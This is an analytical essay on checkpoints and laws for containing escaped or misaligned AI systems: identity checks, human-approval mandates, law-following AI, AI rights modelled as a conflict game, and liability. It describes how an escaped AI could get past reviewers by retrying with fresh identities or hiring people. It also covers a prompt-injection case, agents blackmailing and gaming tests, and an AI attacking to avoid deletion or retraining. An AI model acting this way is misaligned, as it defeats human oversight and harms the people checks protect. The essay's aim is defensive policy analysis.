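Since 2020, European law has required an extra identity check on many electronic payments, which customers often complete by approving the payment on their phone. Because banks obey this law, a thief who ignores it still often needs more than a stolen card number. According to a report by the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority (ECB, 2025), card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require the check. That comparison probably overstates the check's benefit, because thieves may take stolen cards to merchants who don't use it.

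Fraudsters have also learned to persuade customers to approve fraudulent payments themselves. Losses from fraudulent credit transfers in the area rose by 16% in 2024, to €2.2 billion. Customers bore about 85% of these losses, mainly because of such scams. An AI system that can hold thousands of convincing conversations at once could make this problem much worse.

Some outlaws avoid checkpoints altogether. An AI that breaks into a server bypasses the owner, a gang can buy from other criminals, and a hostile state has its own banks. Checkpoints also do little against the sudden attack that Otto and SammyDMartin call a blitz.

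### One attempt or twenty

Suppose an escaped AI system needs a bank account, rented chips and a shipment of laboratory equipment. A different person reviews each request, each reviewer catches half of the bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. The AI then has a ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%, chance of getting past all three.

If the AI has a 12.5% chance of success on each attempt and can try twenty times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.875²⁰, or about 93%. But if the first catch ends the campaign, the chance stays at 12.5%, because the AI gets a second attempt only if the first succeeded.

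In practice, only some catches lead the authorities to the outlaw. The table gives the chance of at least one success in up to twenty attempts.

| Chance that a catch ends the campaign | Each checkpoint catches half | Each checkpoint catches three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93% | 27% |
| 10% | 58% | 12% |
| 50% | 22% | 3% |
| 100% | 12.5% | 1.6% |

If getting caught has no consequences, halving every reviewer's mistakes reduces the outlaw's chance of success from 93% to 27%. If the reviewers stay as they are but half of all catches end the campaign, the chance falls to 22%. What happens after a catch therefore matters as much as the check itself. When a supplier refuses a suspicious order but tells nobody, the outlaw can try again.

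The reviewers' mistakes may not be independent, for instance if all three rely on the same fraud-detection software. Half of the AI's false identities might be good enough that each reviewer catches them only 10% of the time, and the other half poor enough that each reviewer catches them 90% of the time. Each reviewer would still catch half of the bad requests overall, but a single attempt would now succeed 36.5% of the time. If the reviewers always made the same mistakes, the second and third would add nothing and the figure would be 50%. Ending the campaign at the first catch would not lower that figure.

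Correlation between attempts lowers the AI's chance of success. If the AI has only one false identity and cannot improve it, its chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts is about 51%, even if nobody follows up a refusal, because trying again hardly helps when the identity is poor. With a fresh identity each time, the chance would be over 99%. Defenders therefore benefit a lot if new identities are hard to get.

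### Recognising an outlaw that comes back

People prove who they are with something they are, have or know, such as a fingerprint, a phone or a password. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the technology, points out that this depends on a person being a single entity that persists over time and is hard to clone, unlike an AI agent. Most proposals therefore link the agent to a person. The survey describes a registry that records an owner for every credential, and *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes agent identities derived from a user's own login.

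Payment companies have begun to build such systems. *Provable Authority* (2026) summarises several, including a Google protocol that ties the user's signed authorisation to the contents of a particular transaction, and a Visa protocol that lets merchants authenticate agents. The paper also proposes a protocol that would check each request against both a limit per transaction and a limit on the agent's total spending. An agent with a total limit of $1,000, for example, could not make ten payments of $900.

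These systems can show that a registered customer authorised an agent, but not that the customer is honest or that the name on the account belongs to the person in control. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) is sceptical of punishing AI agents through their identifiers because a user can start a new agent with a new identifier. This objection is weaker if each new identifier requires a real person who has not been caught before, since the outlaw would then have to find another person for every attempt.

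Finding people may be easier than it sounds. Krook describes a website called RentAHuman, on which AI agents hire people for errands. One agent advertised for someone to meet its user outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. An outlaw could hire people to open accounts in their own names, using genuine identity documents. Hiring people could also defeat proof of personhood, a proposed credential that shows its holder is a distinct human being without necessarily revealing who. The credential would stop one AI system from posing as a thousand customers, but the system could still pay that many people to apply.

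Krook explains that someone who unknowingly performs one harmless-looking part of a crime is at present usually an "innocent agent" in law and not guilty of it. He suggests that courts may come to expect people who work for AI agents to take reasonable care, for example by making enquiries before accepting a huge transfer of money.

Companies that sell computing power could also check their customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government require cloud companies to identify customers who use large amounts of computing power for AI. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), it would require American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to identify and report foreign customers, and to report certain foreign transactions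 that could be used to train AI. The rule does not seem to be in force. In 2026, *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a page by VOVE ID, which sells identity checks, still described it as awaiting a final version.

Even if the government adopts the rule, it may miss an outlaw who only runs a downloaded model, since the outlaw would need about 16 chips and could rent them under a false American name.

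### How well real checks have worked

In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) tested customer checks by setting up shell companies and asking all the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. Some of the companies looked like risks for corruption or terrorist financing, and others looked innocent. ICIJ (2021), a consortium of investigative journalists, reported that about a third of the banks that asked for more documents did not ask for proof of who really owned the company. Any representative's papers would have satisfied these banks' requests. When a company appeared to carry a high risk of secrecy or terrorism, banks tended to accept or reject it outright instead of investigating. The banks sent these replies before opening any accounts, so some might have asked for proof later.

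Creating the shell company is not very difficult either. In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues asked 1,639 firms in 176 countries to set up companies without identifying the owner, which violates international standards. A substantial number were willing. Firms in OECD countries, most of which are rich, were less compliant with those standards than firms in developing countries.

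The test closest to the three-checkpoint example involved radioactive material. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, created three fictitious companies and applied for licences to buy small quantities. The authorities stopped two of them. GAO used the third company's licence to secure commitments from sellers for several small quantities. Each purchase looked acceptable, but together they amounted to a more dangerous quantity that someone could use in a "dirty bomb".

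In a later test, GAO used forged licences. Two sellers accepted them and a third noticed the forgery, according to the NRC, the American nuclear regulator. Across the two tests, GAO's investigators succeeded in three of six attempts. That happens to match the 50% in the example, but six attempts are far too few for a reliable rate, and the two tests examined different checks.

The forgeries worked because sellers of small quantities did not have to ask the authorities whether a licence was genuine. Sellers of larger quantities did have to ask, but GAO's investigators did not try to buy those amounts, Physics Today reported. In its 2022 report, GAO recommended requiring the same check for small quantities. This would probably help more than training sellers to spot forgeries, because even an excellent forgery fails if the regulator has no record of the licence. It would also let the regulator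 see when one buyer placed small orders with several sellers.

### Approving too much

A common objection to checkpoints is that people stop paying attention when they have too much to approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents that work on people's files, and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions went through on automatic approval. Some users choose this setting to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

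*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports that safety was highest when the system sent only some of an agent's actions to a human reviewer, because each request tires the reviewer and makes the next approval more automatic. Reviewers also agreed only moderately about what counted as risky, scoring 0.52 on 125 actions, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

But fatigue is only part of the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 people without professional software backgrounds a simulated day in which an agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action approved about 40% of those seven, although 18 requests are unlikely to exhaust anyone.

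Another group first wrote standing rules that allowed, forbade or required the agent to ask before spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose to be asked in 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the agent's requests, and about 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead. People may dislike an action in general but agree to it when an agent presents it as the next step in a task.

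These studies tested people supervising their own agents. A bank clerk dealing with a stranger has less reason to trust the request and may be more careful, although the results of experiments with shell companies are not very encouraging.

### Harm spread over many steps

Krook doubts that people can review the decisions of several AI agents working together. The agents make so many decisions in succession that reviewing each one would slow the technology "to a crawl". Reviewing only the critical ones is difficult because it is often unclear which decisions are critical. An email is usually harmless, for instance, but it could contain a company's secrets. Krook also imagines an agent that plans a robbery by hiring one person to rent a van and another to teach its user to pick locks. Neither would necessarily know about the robbery.

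*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how well people notice harm of this kind. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A malicious note in a document leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the report would break the user's instruction.

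Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's earlier actions reduced this to 32.5%. The best display also explained how the earlier actions were connected to the request, and people who used it approved 24%, though the difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. People also took longer to decide with the best display, with a median of 33 seconds compared with 16 for the ordinary prompt.

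Hossain and colleagues also built software that traced the source of each file's contents, and it detected 89% of 120 violations. When the software could block actions, the share of one agent's runs that ended in an unsafe effect fell from 43% to 5%. The software seems to have done better than the people, which is awkward for supporters of human-involvement mandates. But the software needs a trustworthy record of everything the agent has done. An operator can keep such a record of its own agent, while a bank or supplier sees only its own dealings with the outlaw.

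An advantage of that narrow view is that there is less to review. An AI system might take ten thousand steps to plan a fraud but need only one bank account to collect the money, and the bank doesn't have to review the steps. Krook's objection is therefore much stronger against a rule that an operator must approve everything its agents do than against a rule that a bank must approve new accounts. The objection to the bank rule becomes somewhat stronger if the outlaw can divide its business among many banks, as GAO's investigators divided their purchases among sellers, because the banks would then have to share information to notice the pattern.

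Most customers are honest, so a checkpoint can also refuse far more legitimate requests than bad ones. Suppose one request in a thousand is bad, and a reviewer does as well as the volunteers did with the best display, when they refused 14% of legitimate requests. Out of 100,000 requests, the reviewer would stop about 76 of the 100 bad ones and refuse about 14,000 honest ones. Few businesses could work like that, and the people turned away might include defenders who needed something urgently. People could review only the small number of requests that rules or software flag as risky, but an outlaw would then try to look ordinary enough to avoid being flagged.

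### Requiring a person who can do the job

Legislators often require a human reviewer without asking whether the reviewer will be able to catch anything. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The mistake is to assume that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both. The combination has problems of its own, and Crootof and colleagues want legislators to regulate the whole system instead of using a "slap a human in it" strategy. They cite rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as better models.

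Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, similarly criticises newer laws, including the EU's AI Act, for requiring oversight but doing little to ensure that the overseer is capable of it. Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. Every participant followed the robot towards a blocked exit instead of taking a clearly marked safe route, even though it had malfunctioned earlier. People who watch a reliable machine for a long time also become worse at noticing when it fails.

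Htin would require organisations to train reviewers on failures and to design the work so that they have to think. For example, judges might have to write down their reasons before seeing a computer's risk score. A regulator could do something similar for checkpoints by sending forged requests to banks and cloud companies throughout the year and publishing how many they caught. Reviewers would then have a reason to expect bad requests, and legislators would have catch rates, which are mostly missing now.

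How much influence a reviewer needs depends on the purpose of the review. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes people who can only stop a system from those who make its final choice and those who work with it throughout. It attributes the greatest safety benefits to the last role, because a person can then correct mistakes along the way. This makes sense for a hospital using a diagnostic system. A supplier doesn't want to improve an outlaw's plan, so its reviewer only needs to know what to look for and have the power to refuse.

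Reviewers also need a reason to refuse, because a cloud company that turns away a doubtful customer loses the fee. Eckstein and Shapira (2024) describe a similar problem with the outside experts whom companies pay for help in complying with the law, who can keep clients by being lax. They recommend that enforcers treat companies leniently for hiring such experts only if the experts face a real threat of liability or at least have to be transparent. By the same reasoning, a supplier could be liable for shipping goods on a forged licence that it could easily have checked.

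Penalizing the individual reviewer would be less fair and probably less effective than penalizing the firm. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Htin calls a person in that position a "liability sponge". If the firm has to pay, it has a reason to employ enough reviewers and give them time to read what they approve.

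## Laws and rights addressed to AI systems themselves

No law currently applies to AI systems themselves. When a bank refuses to open an account for an escaped AI system, it is obeying a law that applies to the bank. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) illustrates the gap with a founder who staffs a company with AI agents, gives them their first instructions and then leaves them to run it. The agents are not legal persons, and a court may struggle to hold the founder responsible for their decisions, even though their actions will still either comply with the law or break it.

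Legal scholars have proposed two ways to close this gap. One is to build AI systems that obey the law. The other is to let AI systems own property and make contracts, so that they gain from keeping the peace and have something to lose by breaking rules.

### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents should be loyal to their principals only within the law. A law-following AI would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. They call an agent that is loyal without this limit an "AI henchman". They want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, roughly as broad as the duties people have, and to require developers to design agents that rigorously satisfy those duties.

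Earlier writers on this idea mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into code, which is hard with a phrase like "reasonable care". Today's AI systems can read statutes directly, look up cases and consult a lawyer when the answer is unclear. One of OpenAI's models earned top marks in law school exams in 2025, so understanding the law is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about governments. An official may refuse an unlawful order out of conscience or fear of prison, but an AI henchman has neither reason to refuse. Suing afterwards often fails because officials and the state have legal immunity. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) therefore want governments to verify that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them any public power. Kulveit and colleagues feared that rulers would stop depending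 on officials who can refuse to cooperate. Law-following AI would restore part of this check on rulers, but only against illegal orders.

### Making an AI wait for the doctor

Suppose a manager at a health insurer in Washington State tells the company's AI agent to send out denials before the physician review that the state requires. A law-following agent would refuse and hold the denials until a physician had reviewed them. If the manager only told it to clear the backlog by Friday, the agent would have to do so without skipping the review.

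A human-involvement mandate can bind a law-following AI agent only if it is among the laws the agent follows. O'Keefe and colleagues mention core parts of constitutional and criminal law. In the discussion of an earlier forum post, *Law-Following AI 1*, the proposal covers "some defined set" of laws, because following every law seems hard and unnecessary. A rule about insurance reviews would probably not be on a short list of core laws, so legislators would have to add it.

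A human-involvement duty addressed to AI systems would have to be worded carefully. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, suggest that an AI system could follow the rules that would apply to it if it were human. Recent AI safety laws in California and New York similarly describe dangerous conduct by AI as acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them. This test works well for theft but fails for human-involvement mandates. A physician who denies a claim without consulting anyone complies with Washington's rule, so an AI following the rules for physicians would conclude that it could also deny the claim alone. The AI needs a duty written for machines, or an instruction to treat the insurer's legal duties as its own.

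Mandates also differ from place to place. Kolt and colleagues list several laws an AI system might follow, including those where its servers, developer or user are located, or where the people it affects live. If the insurer's agent followed the law where its servers were, the insurer could escape the mandate by renting servers in another state. The patient's location is a better choice for this mandate, although the agent would need to know it.

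### The letter and the spirit of a mandate

Virginia's law on criminal justice decisions requires only "human involvement". Kolt and colleagues contrast textualism, which follows the words of a law, with purposivism, which follows its purpose. A textualist AI might treat the requirement as met once an official had opened the file. A purposivist AI might stop if the same official approved 300 recommendations in an hour, because nobody can consider a case properly in 12 seconds.

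The purposivist reading would do much more to prevent token reviews, but it gives the AI a lot of discretion, including over whether its human supervisor is doing the job well enough. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that following the spirit of the law requires moral and social judgement and so "collapses back into value alignment", the attempt to give AI good values. O'Keefe and colleagues had hoped to avoid relying on value alignment because people disagree about values. Hernandez Delgado also argues that following only the letter of the law is no safer, since a capable AI may look for the nearest loophole.

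This objection is strong but does not remove the difference between law and morality. A court can settle disagreements about what "human involvement" means, and every law-following AI can then apply the ruling, whereas no comparable body settles moral disagreements. Legislators can also write rules that leave less to interpretation. For instance, an AI can fairly easily check whether a dismissal file contains the independent evidence that California's SB 947 requires.

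Strict obedience also has drawbacks. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report a concern that automated compliance could make rarely enforced rules apply far more aggressively than legislators intended. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. An agent that never lets a company skip a review would enforce a mandate much better than an occasional inspection, but it would also hold up urgent work unless the law made an exception for emergencies.

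### Why would a disobedient system obey the law?

A misaligned AI system already fails to do what its principal intended. Hernandez Delgado questions why a system that its developer could not make follow company rules would follow a statute, citing experiments by Anthropic in which AI agents resorted to blackmail and overrode explicit prohibitions. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave better during the test. Hernandez Delgado warns that the result could be "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law under evaluation and breaks it once oversight weakens, and sees no technical reason why obedience to law should be easier to instil than any other value.

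O'Keefe and colleagues accept that AI agents will not follow the law by default. Even so, an agent that often misjudges what its manager wants might still reliably avoid a short list of clearly forbidden acts. Developers can test for this more easily than for good judgement. They could give the agent 10,000 insurance files, leave the physician's review out of some of them, and count how many denials it sends without one. Hernandez Delgado proposes a similar benchmark of legal compliance, combined with monitoring after release and limits on what the agent can do. But a deceptive agent that recognised the test would pass it, so law-following training protects much better against clumsy misalignment than against deliberate deception.

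The objection has less force where the AI does what its principal wants and the principal is the outlaw. If a gang rented a law-following model from an AI company, the model would refuse to run frauds. But the gang could remove the safeguards from an open-weight model instead, as Wroe pointed out, and a hostile state could train its own models to follow illegal orders. Law-following AI therefore constrains outlaws only while they depend on a model that someone else controls. It constrains misaligned systems inside law-abiding companies to the extent that the training worked. It offers little protection against a system that has already hacked its way onto other people's servers, since that system has shown that it will break the law.

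### Conflict as a game

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, assume that some AI systems will be misaligned and ask what would make them behave peacefully anyway. They consider systems that can anticipate how people will react and that have roughly human ability, though possibly well above or below it. Such a system could do enormous harm but could not be sure of winning a fight with humans. In their model, humans and AIs are two players, and each can attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack includes shutting the AI down or retraining it to have different goals. The numbers in the model measure how much each side gets of what it wants.

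| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the humans are going to attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the humans are going to leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better either way, and the same is true for the humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

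Salib and Goldstein think present law pushes people and AI systems into this position. An AI company owns its systems and may delete them, and courts and police would support it. If a system's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, because the replacement is worth much more to the company. A misaligned system that foresees this has a reason to act before anyone notices its real goals.

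Punishing a misaligned AI does not help, because it already expects to be deleted and a fine cannot make it worse off. A legislature would therefore deter very little by making AI systems liable for skipping a mandated human review.

Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma model probably makes conflict between humans and AI look more certain than it is. There are many people and may be many AI systems with different goals, and a single system might rate its chances against all of humanity as very poor. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the situation, and they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

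### Why trade could change the result

An obvious remedy is to promise AI systems that nobody will delete them. Suppose the humans still make the AIs work mostly for human purposes but treat them better, so that the AIs' payoff is 1,500 and the humans' is 3,500. The AIs now prefer obeying to fighting, which would give them 1,000, and the humans prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone, which would give the humans 3,000.

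But this depends on there being 5,000 to divide. If a successful attack were worth only 3,999, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no division could give the AIs more than 1,000 while also giving the humans more than 3,000. The humans would also always be tempted to break the promise, since whatever they give the AIs comes out of their own share.

Salib and Goldstein prefer rights that make both humans and AI systems richer. They would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use as it liked. At present, its owner could keep the computing time. A court can enforce a contract for a vaccine, but a contract in which both sides promised never to attack would be worthless, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it.

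In the model, each such deal is worth only 3 to each side, while a successful attack is worth 5,000 but ends the game. Deals can be repeated, and after 1,667 of them each side has 5,001, which makes trading the better choice.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today, and Israelis became more likely to vote for peace after researchers gave them a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks. These findings make the mechanism plausible, but none of these groups could copy itself or expect to become a thousand times more capable within a few years.

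### What the peace depends on

Above all, an AI must expect to gain more from lawful trade than from seizing power. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which would make later gains count for less, and suggest that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed. That is true only if the discount is very small. Suppose each deal is worth 3, seizing power is worth 5,000, and each deal has one chance in a thousand of being the last. The expected total from trading is then 3,000, however many further deals are possible. Trading is worth more than seizing power only if the chance that any given deal is the last is below 0.06%. An AI might well expect a higher chance than that, because a new government could cancel its rights.

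Human-involvement mandates could give an AI more reason to attack. Suppose a trading arrangement between people and an AI lasts ten years on average, with 300 deals a year, and is worth about 9,000 to each side. If a law requires a person to approve every contract and the number of deals falls to 100 a year, the arrangement is worth only about 3,000 to each side, which is less than the AI would gain by attacking. These payoffs are invented, but a rule that slows trade without making the arrangement last longer will always reduce the reward for keeping the peace.

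Each side must also trust the other. If the AIs expect an attack, they still do better by attacking first, however much they might have gained from trade. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous. People could exploit weak systems, so giving up that chance by granting them rights would be a credible sign of good intentions.

People also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty takes an hour and charges $300. Alice still hires Betty, because the half hour is worth $500 to her. An AI that was short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better itself. But if it was short of electricity, which people also need, it might do better to take the electricity and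 let them "starve in the dark". A job that exists only because of a mandate would give people nothing to sell to an AI that seized power. The AI would no longer need anyone's legal approval, so it would lose nothing by getting rid of the approvers.

Even a lasting peace could leave people with very little. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each can expect to end up with 40% of them. Both would accept any peaceful division that gave them more than that. If the AIs were instead 95% likely to win and the war would destroy only 2%, they could expect 93.1% from fighting, so any peace they would accept would leave people with less than 7%.

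Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would not restrain an AI powerful enough to lose almost nothing by fighting humans and to have no use for their labour. To keep AI systems from reaching that point, they would attach duties to the rights. One possible duty would forbid an AI to improve its own abilities without human oversight. This is a human-involvement mandate addressed to the AI, and a court could fine the AI for disobeying because it would own property. They would base the fine on how much the violation helped the AI gain uncontrollable power, since it might not have caused any harm yet. They also advise against giving AI systems rights to privacy or to copy themselves freely.

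Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, would restrict AI systems from owning assets at all. The two sides disagree about which danger is greater. Salib and Goldstein argue that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so granting it rights could at worst postpone the fight, though they admit a later fight might be harder to win. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could lose control of the economy without any attack, and that property rights for AI could speed up that loss.

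Weil, a law professor, has drafted a more cautious scheme, which Hernandez Delgado describes. Trusted people would hold the contracts and promise to pass the benefits on to the AI in whatever form it asked for. The AI would have no legal rights and could not go to court if they broke the promise.

These rights are meant for misaligned systems with goals of their own. To extend them to systems that companies own, the legislature would have to limit the companies' power to delete the systems and keep what they earn, which the companies would surely resist. A system already running on stolen servers might find lawful trade an attractive alternative to theft. But it would have little reason to come forward unless the law pardoned its earlier crimes, and a pardon would give other systems a reason to escape. The rights would do nothing to restrain outlaw actors. An AI that faithfully serves a gang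 would not leave it in exchange for rights, and the gang might use AI-owned property to hide its money.

### Telling an AI from its copies

A fine deters an AI only if it falls on the AI that broke the law. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household that asks an AI agent to speed up its internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, which consult models from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of these systems has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

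Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI identity that legal enforcement requires. "Thin" identity links each AI to the person behind it, and bank and cloud identity checks try to establish this link. Punishing the AI itself also requires "thick" identity, which groups together the copies and helpers that share the same goals and so count as one agent.

The paper illustrates this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either does something wrong, people blame Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If instead each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on, and the law then has to punish both.

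The same thing could happen with AI on a much larger scale. Suppose a thousand copies share a goal and each holds $1,000. One steals $50,000, passes it to the others and loses its $1,000 when the authorities catch it. The group is $49,000 better off. A court that could treat all the copies as one agent could recover the stolen money and fine the group far more than it had gained. But if the copies had different goals, the fine would mostly punish systems that had nothing to do with the theft.

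Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", owned by people and run by AI systems. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. It could act only by using a secure digital certificate, so every action could be traced to a registered human owner. The AI managing the company could delegate parts of its authority to other systems, but it would do so carefully, because a system with different goals might waste the company's money. Companies that delegated badly would tend to go bankrupt. Arbel and colleagues expect that, over time, each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent with consistent goals.

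This gives them an answer to Hernandez Delgado's objection. An A-corp would generally obey the law even if none of the AI systems running it cared about the law, because fines would leave it with less money for its own goals. The answer holds only if the company has enough to lose. A fine would do little to deter an A-corp with $10,000 in the bank and a chance to steal $1 million, so the law would probably have to require a minimum level of capital.

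The proposal would also remove an existing human-involvement mandate. Delaware, where many American companies are registered, requires company directors to be natural persons. LoPucki, another legal scholar, wants to ban businesses run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and colleagues think A-corps would make crime easier to trace, but they don't expect enough people to adopt them voluntarily. They suggest requiring A-corps for access to things such as American markets and computing power. An escaped AI or a gang wouldn't want to register, so the scheme would reach them only if the companies they dealt with refused unregistered AI systems.

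The law could make AI systems liable with few new legal concepts. Spanish law already lets people sue investment funds that are not legal persons, and Hernandez Delgado suggests treating AI agents similarly. Each agent would have its own pool of money to pay fines, and a regulator could revoke its permission to run.

### Liability for developers and deployers

Courts can already hold the people behind an AI system liable in many cases, which gives companies a reason to test and supervise their agents. Liability is also the easiest of these measures to combine with a human-involvement mandate. It may be hard to prove that a company should have foreseen its agent's actions, but it is much easier to prove that the company never employed the reviewer the law required.

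Arbel and colleagues think holding people responsible for their AI systems is necessary but not enough. The person responsible may be abroad, dead, impossible to find or unable to pay. Even a careful company cannot watch every decision its agents make, since the point of using an agent is to avoid making those decisions oneself. They compare relying on human responsibility alone to a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart for an employee's murderous rampage but not the employee. The comparison is a little unfair, because a company can retrain or switch off an AI agent much more easily than it can change an employee's character, though it must first find out that something is wrong.

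Insurance weakens the incentive further, because a company whose insurer pays for the damage has a reason to be careful only if the insurer charges more for risky behaviour or insists on precautions. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues note that insurers do not seem to have improved cybersecurity much in this way. Courts may also hesitate to blame a company fully when its agent used criminal means to carry out a harmless instruction. One proposal discussed at the workshop would treat an AI's conduct as unreasonable if it caused injuries at a higher rate than the combined rate for people and AI systems in the same activity. Courts would not have to decide what the AI intended, but they would need reliable accident figures, and catastrophes are too rare to provide them.

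Liability works best for misaligned systems inside law-abiding companies, because those companies have money and want to stay in business. A company can also be held liable if its carelessness let an AI escape. That gives companies a reason to prevent escapes, but it does not stop an AI that has already escaped, and a company cannot pay damages that exceed its assets. Gangs can be held liable only if the police find them, and a hostile state is unlikely to pay damages awarded by a foreign court.

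## What human approval costs defenders

A company that is liable for skipping a required review has good reason to employ a reviewer. For most businesses, that means a higher wage bill and slower service. A company defending against an attacker could lose because it had to wait for the review.

The best measurements of the wait for human approval come from computer security and software. They show how long work takes when people are involved, but none isolates the effect of a legal mandate. Much of that time is spent testing or waiting for a skilled person to become free, and repealing a mandate would not shorten either.

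### How quickly attackers use a flaw

Researchers and software companies record security flaws in a public catalogue, where each flaw gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The catalogue grew very fast in 2026, partly because AI systems had become good at finding flaws. At mid-year, new entries were more than 46% above the original forecast, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). By early November, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 93,450 entries for the year (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026).

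Attacks grew much more slowly. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck's half-yearly review, found 495 flaws that attackers were first known to have used in the first half of 2026. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts the number of newly exploited flaws at 1.4% of the number published, down from 1.9% a year earlier and a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Many of the 495 flaws were old, so attackers may still use more of those published in 2026. But they had used only about 200 flaws within a month of publication, roughly the same as in 2024 and 2025.

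Defenders therefore have to repair only a few hundred of the tens of thousands of flaws quickly, but it is hard to know which ones. The median time from publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, which still leaves time for a person to approve most repairs. But attackers had begun using 23% of the 495 flaws by the day of publication. Faster approval would seldom have helped with those, because defenders usually had no repair to approve yet.

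Attackers used about 200 of the 495 flaws within a month of publication, including about 116 that were already in use by the day of publication. That leaves about 84 first attacked later in the month. If those first attacks were spread evenly, each extra day of delay would expose an organisation to about three more flaws. The attacks probably cluster in the first few days, so the first day of delay adds more risk than the tenth. A typical organisation would be exposed to fewer flaws, because it runs only some of the affected software.

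Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that investigates break-ins, uses a different measure and gets a more alarming result. Its average time to exploit a flaw was 63 days in 2018 and has since turned negative, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, which means that attacks tend to start before a patch exists. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can greatly lower an average, which may explain much of the difference from VulnCheck's median. In any case, approvers are not responsible for attacks that start before there is a patch to approve.

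### Where the defenders' time goes

Garrity reports that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, now advises organisations to repair the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days. Most organisations take far longer. Verizon's 2026 study of more than 22,000 data breaches found that organisations installed more patches in 2025 but fell further behind, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026). The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that the typical organisation faced about 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier, and that the time to fully resolve one rose from 32 days to 43.

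Approval rules are unlikely to have caused that increase. Nothing suggests that they became much stricter during the year, while the number of flaws rose. If a manager takes a day to approve each repair, that day is about 2% of the 43 days but a third of CISA's three-day limit. A rule that is harmless for routine repairs could therefore do real damage in the few urgent cases.

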